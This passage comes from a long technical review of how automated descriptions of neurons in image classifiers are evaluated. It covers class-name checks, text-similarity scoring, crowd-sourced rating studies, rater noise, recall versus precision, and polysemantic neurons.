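| notebook | means the same as "laptop", another class |
| crane | two classes share the name: a bird and a machine |
| planetarium | 34 of the 50 validation images show one building in Buenos Aires |

Researchers ran a version of CLIP on the training images labeled "tiger cat". It classified 57% of them as tabby cats, 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats. The model makes mistakes, but the researchers trust the figure for tigers as an estimate of how many the class contains. A neuron trained on these images should respond to tabbies and some tigers, so a description that mentions both would be better than the class name.

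The canoe neuron causes a different problem. Its training images are mostly canoes, with many kayaks among them, but the probing images usually come from the validation set. A method that captions the top-activating images will probably produce the description "kayaks". That description is true of the images and partly true of the neuron, but it is scored as wrong because the class name is "canoe".

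Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, using seven trained annotators who could consult model suggestions. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images contained objects from more than one class, and 3.8% contained no object from any class. The annotators also had to rename classes, because the original names often misrepresented the images.

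Wrong labels on validation images directly affect the class-name score of INVERT, which uses those labels, but not that of CLIP-Dissect or MILAN, which don't. For the other methods, the errors matter mainly because they suggest that the training labels, which shaped the neuron, may also be wrong. ImageNet's training and validation images were collected in much the same way, but the canoes show that the two sets can differ, so the 12% figure may not apply to the training images. Images with several objects are a more direct problem for methods that write captions. Kisel and colleagues show a picture from the class "computer mouse" that contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a desk, a keyboard and a printer. A method could reasonably describe several such pictures as "computer desk" and still score poorly against the class name.

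### Right answers in other words

Even when the class name is right, a correct description may use different words. How much this lowers the score is hard to measure for neurons, but it has been measured for a closely related task. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had language models that accept images classify ImageNet photographs, and compared several ways of matching the answers to the class names.

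In one setup, the model was given the list of 1,000 class names and had to pick one. Under exact matching, LLaVA-OneVision got 43.4% right against the original labels. Many of its answers were not on the list, and replacing each of these with the class name closest in meaning, according to a text encoder, raised accuracy to 52.7%. Without any list, and with every answer matched to the closest name, accuracy was 62.0%, so the list and exact matching had together lowered the score by almost 19 percentage points. GPT-4o gave far fewer answers outside the list and gained only one point from the matching.

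The researchers also had to treat pairs such as "notebook" and "laptop" as the same answer, and the choice of text encoder changed the results. Matching by meaning only partly fixes the problem. For Qwen3-VL, another model, it assigned 39% of the off-list answers to the right class. Some of the other 61% were surely wrong, but others may have been good answers that the encoder matched badly.

This suggests that free-text methods for describing neurons lose points on the class-name check because of their wording, and that some lose more than others.

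### Settings chosen on the final layer

Oikarinen and Weng tuned CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50's output neurons. The settings that work best for those neurons may not work well for hidden ones.

WPMI, the simpler of the method's two main formulas, scores how well each word fits all of a neuron's 28 most strongly activating images. Oikarinen and Weng tuned the number 28 on the output neurons, along with how sharply CLIP's scores separate good words from bad ones and how heavily to penalize words that fit many neurons. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so 28 images fit within one class. A hidden neuron that responds to red may have thousands of good examples in the same set, and a neuron for some rare object may have ten, so there is no particular reason for 28 to suit either.

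SoftWPMI, the default, replaces the sharp limit with weights. Leaving aside the penalty for common words, each image adds the following amount to a word's score:

log(1 + *w*(*p* − 1))

Here *p* is the probability that CLIP gives the word for that image, and *w* is the image's weight. The weight falls from 0.998 for the most strongly activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the other 49,900. If CLIP gives a word almost no probability, the word loses about 6.2 points on the top image and 3.5 on the hundredth. Using only 100 images is reasonable for a neuron with 50 good examples, but it leaves out most of the evidence about a neuron that responds to a common colour.

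The best settings seem to depend on the probing images. Switching from the ImageNet validation set to CIFAR-100 halved SoftWPMI's exact matches and lowered WPMI's from 87.0% to 23.8%. A third formula, which compares how the neuron and CLIP rank the images, fell from 89.8% to 36.3%. WPMI lost the largest share of its matches, as one would expect if 28 suited ImageNet in particular. But every formula got worse, and the researchers didn't report results for values other than 28 on CIFAR-100, so this is only suggestive.

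Bai and colleagues also used a sample of 26 output neurons to compare three language models for the caption-summarizing step of their method. The mpnet similarity was 0.140 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, their usual choice, 0.451 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.473 with LLaMA2. They concluded that newer models improve the descriptions. But the version with GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 0.459 on all 1,000 output neurons, so the apparent improvement only brings the score back to its normal level. Either the 26 neurons were very unusual or something else differed in that run.

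In the experiment with single-word captions, the class-name scores barely changed, but the descriptions of hidden neurons got worse. This is the clearest evidence against tuning on the final layer, because a developer who looked only at the scores would have seen no reason to keep the better captions.

### Human descriptions as reference answers

The obvious remedy is to collect reference answers for hidden neurons, such as MILANNOTATIONS, the human descriptions used to train MILAN, with three per neuron. Bai and colleagues used this set to compare methods on ResNet-152 and found that describing every neuron as "depictions" scored higher than any of the methods. To limit noise, they kept only neurons for which at least two of the three descriptions had a CLIP similarity above 0.81, and drew 103 of them from the four main hidden stages. They used a version of MILAN trained on Places365 networks,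 so it had not learned from the reference answers for ResNet-152.

They scored each method and the constant against the human descriptions, and the human descriptions of each neuron against one another:

| Measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | "depictions" | Human against human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| mpnet similarity | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.122 |
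| BERTScore | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.848 |

The constant scores higher than the real methods on all three measures, but not in every layer. In the last stage, Describe-and-Dissect scored higher than the constant by 0.0005 on CLIP similarity and by 0.006 on BERTScore.

The last column shows an equally serious problem. Under mpnet, two people's descriptions of the same neuron are less similar to each other than to the descriptions from CLIP-Dissect or MILAN, even though Bai and colleagues had selected these neurons for agreement. A careful human description would score far below "depictions" on this measure.

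The ranking of the three real methods also depends on the encoder. Describe-and-Dissect is first under CLIP similarity and last under mpnet, and CLIP-Dissect is the reverse. In a later experiment, Bai and colleagues call CLIP similarity the better indicator for free-text descriptions. They may be right, but using it here also puts their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, first instead of last.

They conclude that nobody should rely on MILANNOTATIONS to compare methods. The numbers support this conclusion, at least for scoring by text similarity. Better agreement between annotators would reduce the noise, but the annotators only saw the regions that activated each neuron most strongly. Even perfect annotations would describe only those regions, and the neuron may respond to other things too.

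### Guessing an image's class from a hidden neuron

Oikarinen and Weng tried an indirect test that needs no reference answers for hidden neurons. A reviewer had suggested checking whether descriptions of hidden neurons reveal the class of an image. The test has four steps:

1. Run an image through ResNet-50 and note the class that the network predicts.
2. Find the neuron in the last hidden layer that contributes most to that prediction, meaning the one with the highest product of activation and weight.
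3. Look up the description that a method gave this neuron.
4. Guess the class whose name is closest to the description, using the average of CLIP and mpnet similarity.

Guesses based on CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were right for 10.28% of images, compared with 3.36% for Network Dissection's and 2.31% for MILAN's. Random guessing would be right for 0.1%, so all three sets of descriptions carry some information about what the neurons do. The test is automatic, and it uses the neurons' responses to ordinary images rather than only to the images that activate them most.

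Oikarinen and Weng point out that the top neuron often has a quite different role from the class, so even perfect descriptions would score well below 100%. Nobody knows how far below, so it is unclear what counts as a good score. They argue that comparing the methods is still fair, because all the methods describe the same neurons.

The test can reward wrong descriptions, which weakens this argument. Suppose the neuron that contributes most to "zebra" responds to stripes. Describing it as "zebra" gives the right guess, while the correct description, "stripes", may lead to a guess of some other striped thing. Likewise, a correct "bird feeder" could score lower than an incorrect "hummingbird". The test therefore favours methods that describe hidden neurons as if they were class neurons, an error that the class-name check fails to detect. Network Dissection is at a further disadvantage because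 its word list lacks the ImageNet class names. CLIP-Dissect's threefold lead probably comes partly from better descriptions, but part of it could come from the difference in vocabulary.

Another result from the same paper supports the view that CLIP-Dissect works reasonably well in the last hidden layer. The researchers compared the weight between each hidden neuron and each class neuron with the similarity between the hidden neuron's description and the class name. The correlation was 0.12 over all 2 million weights and 0.26 over the 50,000 highest. Descriptions assigned at random should give a correlation near zero. The relationship is weak, and the comparison doesn't test descriptions in earlier layers, where neurons have no direct connection to the classes.

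Bai and colleagues designed a test that avoids some of these problems. They took classes from other datasets, such as CIFAR-100, and for each class found the neuron in the last hidden stage of ResNet-50 whose description was closest to the class name. They then measured how well that neuron's activation separated images of the class from other images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neurons chosen using Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions averaged 0.740 on CIFAR-100 and 0.709 on Places365, compared with 0.651 and 0.650 for those chosen using MILAN's.

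In this test, a description has to agree with the neuron's activations on labelled images, and text similarity is used only to select the neuron. If a method calls a stripes neuron "zebra", the score should drop because the neuron also responds to other striped things. The test's weakness is that it covers only neurons whose descriptions are closest to some class name, so a method could describe most of the layer badly without lowering its score. Bai and colleagues also ran the test only on their own method and MILAN.

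### The case for keeping the check

None of these alternatives fully matches the practical advantages of the class-name check. The check needs no human raters or image generator, and it covers all 1,000 output neurons instead of a sample. A developer can repeat it after every change to a method. Describing the neurons is often quick too. CLIP-Dissect took under four minutes for five hidden layers of ResNet-50, while MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours. Because the correct answers are fixed, other researchers can rerun the check and look for the cause if their scores differ.

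The class-name test is also easy, so failing it is informative. An output neuron has one main role with a name, and the usual probing dataset contains dozens of examples of it. A method that can't describe such a neuron is unlikely to do better on a polysemantic one. For example, the version of CLIP-Dissect with plain cosine similarity missed most of the class names, and Oikarinen and Weng judged only one of its descriptions of eight hidden neurons adequate. MILAN also had low class-name scores and performed near chance in the tests by Kopf and colleagues, although it may have been at a disadvantage on output neurons.

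CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect rank in opposite orders on class-name scores and human ratings, which suggests that the class-name check is much less useful for choosing between methods that pass it.

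## Asking people whether a description fits the top-activating images

In the study where human ratings put Describe-and-Dissect ahead of CLIP-Dissect, paid workers looked at ten images per neuron and judged four descriptions of them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that researchers have given surprisingly little attention to how they design such studies. The designs vary a good deal, and some of the differences change which method scores best.

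### Early designs

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had people write the descriptions themselves. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, saw the 60 images that most activated a neuron, each showing only the region responsible. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six types, from simple colours up to whole scenes. The researchers added three images with strongly negative scores, and workers could submit the task only if they had marked all three as misfits. A neuron's score was the share of images that fitted the theme, and the researchers counted only neurons above 75% when they compared types. The score depends partly on the worker's wording, since someone who writes "animal" will find fewer misfits than someone who writes "dog".

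Bau and colleagues had descriptions from a program to check, so their raters voted yes or no on a finished description. The extended version of their paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), adds that they mixed the program's descriptions at random with human-written ones and did not reveal which was which. These are the shares that raters accepted in the five convolutional layers of AlexNet:

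| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The test covered only neurons with human-written descriptions that a first group of raters had accepted. The top row shows how a second group rated those descriptions, rejecting between 9% and 24% of them. Its acceptance rates give a rough idea of the highest score a method could realistically get. The 71% in the last layer is fairly good compared with the 91% for human-written descriptions.

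*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) evaluated FALCON by showing raters two groups of images. Group A contained crops of the images that activated the neuron most. Group B contained images that produced similar activations in the rest of the layer but activated this neuron only weakly. One neuron responded to komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. The words "white" and "dog" fitted images in both groups, so only "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded" distinguished the groups.

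Three workers judged each of 600 words from FALCON's descriptions. By their votes, 84% of the words were relevant, as were 95% of the words that FALCON ranked first in each description. In a second study, on 115 neurons, workers chose the description that best fitted Group A but not Group B. They chose FALCON's 86.40% of the time, MILAN's 13.47% and Network Dissection's 0.12%.

Group B is useful because it can expose a description that is too broad. However, the second study's comparison of methods is lopsided. FALCON uses the Group B images to discard words before choosing a description, while the other two methods don't use them. The study also considered only neurons that met FALCON's criteria, which required more than ten images above a high activation threshold. Only 0.68% of the neurons in the last hidden layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 met this requirement, compared with 6% to 26% in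 networks trained without class labels.

### Choosing the neurons and the images

Oikarinen and Weng avoided this selection problem by drawing neurons at random from each layer, as did Bai and colleagues. Their averages therefore include neurons that may have no simple description, which lowers every method's score but shows what a user could expect from a whole layer.

The next decision is whether to rank the images by the mean or the maximum of the neuron's grid of numbers. The mean favours images in which the pattern covers a large area, while the maximum favours images in which it appears very clearly in one spot, even a small one. For a neuron that responds to wheels, a rack full of bicycles might rank highest by the mean, and a truck with one very clear wheel might rank highest by the maximum.

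Bai and colleagues ranked images by the mean, which CLIP-Dissect also uses, so their raters saw the kind of images that CLIP-Dissect worked from. The people who wrote MILAN's training descriptions saw images ranked by the maximum, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking would probably have suited MILAN better. They see no ranking that would be fair to all methods, and nobody has measured how much MILAN would gain from using the maximum.

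Researchers must also decide whether to show whole images, crops or highlighted regions. Bai and colleagues describe a neuron in an early layer whose top-activating images show only blue when cropped to the active regions, while the whole images show water scenes. They consider "aquatic" the richer description and use the example to argue for showing whole images. But if the neuron responds only to the colour, raters who see whole images would accept a wrong description, as probably happened with the "underwater" neuron in ResNet-152.

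The effect of the number of images is less obvious. Raters can take in ten images quickly, which keeps the cost down. A description is less likely to fit 60 images by luck, but the larger set includes images that activate the neuron less strongly, and these often match the description less well.

### The question and the scale

In their first study, Oikarinen and Weng asked raters whether a description matched a set of ten images. Raters were to answer "yes" if it described most of the images well and "no" if it described most of them poorly. "Maybe" was for descriptions that fit three to six images well, or that fit most of them but were slightly wrong or too generic. Under this rule, "animals" gets at most half a point for ten pictures of sea lions because it is too generic.

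Bai and colleagues asked whether the description "accurately describes most of the above 10 images", with five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". "Animals" accurately describes ten pictures of sea lions, so a rater who took the question literally could give it the full five points. Whether vague descriptions lose points can therefore depend on small differences in wording.

How to read an average depends on the scale. This first study averaged 0.655, counting a "maybe" as half a point. Oikarinen and Weng suggest reading the average as the percentage of neurons that the method describes well, but note that 0.5 could come from all "maybe" answers or from an even split between "yes" and "no". Similarly, 0.655 could mean 65.5% "yes" and 34.5% "no", or 31% "yes" and 69% "maybe". Reporting the percentage of each answer would show which mix produced the average.

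Asking workers to choose the best description avoids this ambiguity, but the result then depends on the alternatives. Workers chose FALCON's descriptions 86% of the time over those from MILAN and Network Dissection. When Kalibhat and colleagues compared FALCON with a variant that used a different captioning model, workers chose the standard version only 58% of the time. Forced choice also doesn't show whether the chosen description is good, because workers have to pick one even if all of them are bad.

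### Recruiting and screening raters

Most of these studies used Mechanical Turk. Oikarinen and Weng, as well as Bai and colleagues, accepted only workers in the United States with an approval rate above 98% and about 10,000 approved tasks. Kalibhat and colleagues required an approval rate above 90% and 500 approved tasks.

The pay suggests how much thought raters give a task. Oikarinen and Weng paid 5 cents to rate one description, and Bai and colleagues paid 8 cents to rate four and pick the best. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the published version of the paper by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, estimates that a 5-cent task in a later study, with 15 images, took about 15 seconds, or $12 an hour. At that rate, 8 cents pays for 24 seconds of work, in which a rater has to look at ten images and make five decisions.

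Researchers screen out careless answers in several ways. Zhou and colleagues planted three images for which the correct answer was known. Kalibhat and colleagues judged whether a worker was reliable from a few tasks with obviously poor descriptions, though they had no deliberate control questions. Bai and colleagues discarded a worker's whole response if the worker rated another description higher than the one they picked as best.

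They kept 1,744 of 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18, so the screen removed 27% overall. It catches some random clicking, but by no means all of it. A random clicker passes if the other three descriptions have ratings no higher than the chosen one, which happens with probability

(1³ + 2³ + 3³ + 4³ + 5³) / 5⁴ = 225 / 625 = 0.36

A worker who gives all four descriptions the same rating always passes. If every discarded response came from random clicking, and everyone else was consistent, about a fifth of the remaining responses would also be random. The real share is probably lower, since careful people also misclick or change their minds.

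### The two CLIP-Dissect studies

In the first study, two evaluators judged the same 500 neurons, 50 from each of five layers in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. In the second, three Mechanical Turk workers rated each description on a five-point scale. This study covered 200 random neurons per layer, or all of them in layers with fewer than 200, and included all the neurons from the first study. The mean rating was 3.57, between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree".

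| Network and study | conv1 | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, two evaluators (0 to 1) | 0.805 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.410 | 0.695 |
| ResNet-50, two evaluators (0 to 1) | 0.815 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.695 |
| ResNet-18, workers (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| ResNet-50, workers (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.50 |

The first layer scores highest in both studies, and the last layer generally scores next highest. Oikarinen and Weng think these layers do best because their neurons respond to clear simple patterns or clear objects.

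Relative to the rating scale, the layers differ much less in the second study. The best and worst layers are 0.405 apart in the first study, or 40% of the scale, and 0.57 apart in the second, or 14% of its four-point range. The second study's larger sample may explain some of this, because it makes extreme averages less likely. Careless answers would also narrow the gap, because they pull the ratings of both good and bad descriptions towards the middle.

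Oikarinen and Weng measured this noise with a baseline. For ten neurons per layer, they replaced the description with a random word from the concept set. These descriptions should have scored close to 1 ("strongly disagree"), but they averaged 2.61, which is closer to 3, the average for a worker who clicks at random, than to 2 ("disagree"). Some of the random words will have fit by chance, but Oikarinen and Weng also see the result as a sign of noisy answers.

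CLIP-Dissect's average rating of 3.57 is (3.57 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 64%, of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top. Measured from the random-word average instead, it is (3.57 − 2.61) / (5 − 2.61), or 40%, of the way to the top. The second figure is fairer but probably a little low, because workers who rate random words too generously are likely to rate perfect descriptions too harshly as well. If a perfect description averaged 4.5 in practice, CLIP-Dissect would be about halfway between random and perfect. Its descriptions are clearly better than random, as Oikarinen and Weng conclude.

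Raters can be much better at rejecting wrong descriptions. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) reports a survey of 20 people about units in a network trained on sketches. The researchers wrote the descriptions by hand and deliberately made 40% of them wrong, but still related to the sketches, so that they would be harder to spot than random words. Respondents accepted only 8.8% of the wrong descriptions, compared with 77.5% of the correct ones. The survey covered just ten units and had a "don't know" option, so its results are not directly comparable with the baseline of 2.61, but they suggest that a baseline that high comes from how a study is run and that researchers could lower it.

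### The Describe-and-Dissect study

Bai and colleagues randomly selected neurons from four hidden layers of each network, 200 per layer in ResNet-50 and 50 per layer in ResNet-18. For each neuron, three workers saw ten images and the descriptions from four methods, which gave 3,000 responses in total.

| | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, mean rating | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
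| ResNet-50, chosen as best | 12.71% | 13.29% | 23.11% | 50.89% |
| ResNet-18, mean rating | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| ResNet-18, chosen as best | 12.62% | 13.32% | 19.39% | 54.67% |

Describe-and-Dissect wins by a wide margin in both networks. The standard errors are at most 0.06 points, so sampling error cannot explain its lead. The ratings and the choices are not fully independent, because the screen kept only responses in which the two agreed. They can still rank the other methods differently. In ResNet-18, for example, Network Dissection has a higher mean rating than MILAN, but workers chose MILAN as the best slightly more often.

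The setup gave the winner, Describe-and-Dissect, an advantage because raters checked its descriptions against much the same images that it had summarized. It had selected the ten images itself, from a probing dataset to which it adds crops of strongly activating regions. Bai and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that their image set contains those of the other methods, so it should best show what activates the neuron. CLIP-Dissect also ranks images by mean activation, so it probably lost little from this, but MILAN may have lost more.

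There was no random baseline, so the lower ratings are hard to interpret. If random words had again averaged 2.61, Network Dissection's 3.14 on ResNet-50 would be only about half a point better than random. The consistency screen may have removed some of the noise, in which case random words would have scored lower and Network Dissection's lead over them would be larger.

Ratings also vary between studies. On the same four layers of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect averaged 3.44 in its own study and 3.67 in this one, although both used the same number of images and the same scale. The difference of 0.23 is nearly half the gap between CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 3.97 in a smaller test on the same layers, and 3.93 in another, where volunteers rated the descriptions and could exclude neurons they found uninterpretable. As with class-name scores, only ratings from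 the same study are safe to compare. Bai and colleagues advise caution about their results because different choices of probing images, ranking or highlighting would have changed them.

### Agreement and expertise

The two evaluators in the first CLIP-Dissect study gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons. Nearly all their disagreements involved a "maybe", and one said "yes" and the other "no" for only 2.4% of the neurons. In the first FALCON study, the workers' selections of words overlapped by 79% on average. These percentages are hard to compare because people who answer at random also agree some of the time, and more often when there are fewer options.

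Fleiss's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose both evaluators answered "yes" for 50% of neurons, "maybe" for 31% and "no" for 19%, which would give the reported average of 0.655. They would agree by chance on 0.50² + 0.31² + 0.19², or about 38%, of neurons. With the observed agreement of 0.684, kappa would be (0.684 − 0.382) / (1 − 0.382), or about 0.49, which is roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

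*Beyond Top Activations* reports kappa for a related task, in which people judge whether a single image shows the thing named in a description. On ten neurons with clear descriptions, such as "lizard", Mechanical Turk workers reached 0.395, while three members of the research team rating images for the same neurons reached 0.774. In the main study, which used descriptions from five automated methods, the workers' agreement fell to 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for a vision transformer. The researchers attribute this partly to careless answers and partly to unclear descriptions. For example, MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't name anything a rater could look for in an image.

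Better raters therefore agree more, at least on this task. The images came from the neuron's whole range of activations, so agreement on ten top-activating images could differ. The same work later estimates each worker's error rate and corrects for it.

Raters' expertise may affect how methods rank, but this has not been established. *Beyond Top Activations* notes that workers without domain knowledge may favour simpler descriptions. "Komondor" is an excellent description of the komondor neuron, but a rater who does not know the word may prefer "white dog". Bai and colleagues encouraged workers to look up unfamiliar words in a dictionary or an image search, but few are likely to do that often for 8 cents. An experiment could test the effect by giving the same descriptions to dog breeders and ordinary workers and checking whether the order of the methods changes.

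### General and fluent wording

The study by Bai and colleagues raises a similar worry about style. Describe-and-Dissect produces phrases, some of them broad. One set of descriptions in the study was "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns". If the images show black and white window blinds, "monochrome patterns" fits them, and it still fits if two of the ten show a fence and a crossword. "Blinds" is more informative but easier to reject. Raters may also simply prefer a well-formed phrase to a single word.

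None of these studies tested either effect directly. The constant description "depictions" scored highest on text similarity, but people looking at the images might not rate it highly.

The indirect evidence mostly points the other way. MILAN also writes phrases, which Oikarinen and Weng say are often too generic, yet workers rated them well below CLIP-Dissect's single words. So a description doesn't get a higher rating just because it is a phrase or is vague. Bai and colleagues also had people rate Describe-and-Dissect without its last step, which uses generated images to choose among the candidate descriptions. For one neuron, that step replaced "Visual Elements" with "colorful festive settings". It raised the mean rating across the four layers from 3.84 to 3.97, so raters appear to give some credit for better descriptions, though not much. Even without this step, Describe-and-Dissect was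 rated higher than CLIP-Dissect was in either study.

A separate random baseline for each method would show how much of its rating comes from style. Researchers could shuffle a method's descriptions among the neurons and have workers rate how well each one fits its new images. If shuffled phrases from Describe-and-Dissect scored 3.1 and shuffled words from CLIP-Dissect scored 2.6, general wording would account for the whole 0.48 gap between the methods' original ratings on ResNet-50. If both scored 2.6, the gap would come from better descriptions of those ten images.

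## What the top-activating images leave out

With careful raters and a good baseline, a study can measure quite reliably how well a description fits a neuron's ten top-activating images. But in a probing dataset of 50,000 images, the rating doesn't depend on the other 49,990. Raters never see what the neuron does at lower activations, so they can approve a description that is far too broad.

### Why the ratings measure only recall

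A neuron description is in effect a prediction of which images activate the neuron highly. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore analyse the ratings with two standard measures of prediction. They count an image as active if the neuron's activation on it is in some top share, and as fitting the description if at least half of the raters see the described thing in it. Then:

recall = active images that fit the description / all active images

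precision = active images that fit the description / all images that fit the description

Rating the top-activating images measures recall but not precision. Computing recall requires concept labels only for the active images, which the raters provide. Computing precision also requires the number of fitting images in the rest of the dataset, which the raters never see. In the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues, workers marked each image that did not fit, so the score is exactly recall. Most later studies ask for one judgement about the whole set, so their scores only approximate recall.

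The imaginary pet neuron shows what recall misses. It activates on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo:

| Description | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

"Animal" fits all three active images, so its recall is 3/3, the same as for the correct description. It also fits the three images that do not activate the neuron, so its precision is only 3/6. "Dog" fits two of the three active images, so its recall is 2/3. Both dog images activate the neuron, so its precision is 2/2. Precision alone is no better than recall alone, since even "cat" has perfect precision.

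The description "photograph" likewise has perfect recall for every neuron. Raters can mark down descriptions this broad if the instructions tell them to, as in the first CLIP-Dissect study, but they have to guess how broad is too broad. Suppose another neuron responds to all animals, but its top-activating images happen to show dogs and cats. The correct description would be "animal" rather than "pet", yet the raters would see the same kind of images as before.

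With very few images, recall can fail to catch even descriptions that are too narrow, such as "dog" for the pet neuron. Suppose the neuron's activation is 9 and 8 on the two dogs and 6 on the cat. A rater who sees only the top two images will find that "dog" fits both. Real studies come close to this, because ten images would cover only a fifth of the sea lions in the ImageNet validation set. If a sea lion neuron also responded to penguins, but slightly less strongly, the penguins might not appear among the ten.

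Such a strict cutoff is also unsuitable for measuring precision. If only the top ten images count as active, the correct description of a perfect sea lion neuron gets a precision of 10/50, or 0.2. A fair measurement needs a looser cutoff, and therefore labels for many more images.

### Further down the ranking

In an appendix to the CLIP-Dissect paper, Oikarinen and Weng displayed random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each neuron's activations, for some of the most interpretable neurons in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The descriptions tended to fit the top 0.1% quite well, but images in the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different things, only slightly related to the description. Descriptions of colours fit these wider ranges better than descriptions of objects did.

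Some of this mismatch arises because few images show the concept, as Oikarinen and Weng recognise. Only 50 images, or 0.1% of the total, show sea lions, so at least 450 of the 500 images in a perfect sea lion neuron's top 1% must show something else. A neuron for blue things could fill its top 1% with matching images, because blue things appear in thousands of them. The mismatch is a problem only if the neuron still activates on the images that don't match. If its activation is near zero from the fifty-first image on, "sea lion" remains a complete description.

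Oikarinen and Weng examined this in their paper on linear explanations. They set the activations of neurons in ResNet-50 to zero, one neuron at a time, and ran the network on the ImageNet validation set. For each image, they combined the change in accuracy and the change in loss into one number. The loss is higher when the network gives the correct class less probability. They added up the absolute values of these numbers to get the neuron's total effect, then calculated how much of it came from the images that activated the neuron most. If every image mattered equally, the top 2% of images would account for 2% of the effect.

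| Top-activating images | Share of all images | Share of effect, conv1 | Share of effect, layer4 | Share of effect, all five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The 15 top-activating images that MILAN uses account for about 0.25% of the average neuron's effect, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses account for about 1.5%. Covering half of the effect would take between 5,000 and 25,000 images. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the highest activations are not enough to describe a neuron or to judge a description of it.

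The top images matter more than others. In the last column, each of the top 15 has on average 8.6 times the effect of a typical image. In the first layer, the ratio is only 1.8, which makes sense for neurons that respond to colours and textures found in nearly every photograph.

I would not read these figures as the share of a neuron's role that a description misses, however.

If a neuron's activation is usually around 0.4, setting it to zero subtracts about 0.4 on almost every image, and the later layers, which were trained with that constant present, may change their output slightly each time. A description of the neuron doesn't need to explain that constant. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid most of this problem, and Oikarinen and Weng use the average as the baseline in another test in the same paper. Ignoring the signs of the changes also lets many tiny ones add up.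 The lower activations' true share is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, though it would have to be far smaller for 15 images to be enough.

Individual neurons give more direct evidence. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from zero to a neuron's maximum activation into eight equal intervals and plotted which classes the images in each interval belonged to. Neuron 140 in the last hidden stage of ResNet-50 responds to birds across the whole range, with different kinds of bird at different levels. Neuron 136 in the same stage responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The older description methods found only the snow. Raters looking at ten pictures of snow would have approved that description, but someone who deleted the neuron to stop the network from relying on snow might not have expected the effect on dogs.

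### Neurons with several roles

Neuron 136 is polysemantic, and such neurons seem to be common. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) describes the same difficulty in neuroscience, where single neurons also respond to several independent stimuli. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a layer that represents more patterns than it has neurons must spread the patterns across shared neurons.

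The rating of a polysemantic neuron depends on how the images for its different roles rank. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to snow and to dogs. Its top ten images will show about five of each, and "snow" will have a recall of around 0.5. If the response to dogs is slightly weaker, so that every snow picture ranks above every dog picture, all ten images will show snow and the recall will rise to 1. The neuron still has two roles, and the description covers only one of them. A high rating can therefore mean that the neuron has only one role, or that one of its roles fills the top of the ranking.

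### Other datasets, other top images

The top-activating images also depend on which images the researcher supplies. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed the same effect with text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran sentences from four sources through BERT, a language model, and read the ten that most activated each neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the top examples for neuron 221 in the final layer were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

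Each of these sets would support a confident description, and a rater who saw only that set would have no reason to object to the description. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

Two annotators from a group of six looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also both found one in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons in the layer. A clear theme in the top ten is therefore weak evidence that a BERT neuron has a role of its own.

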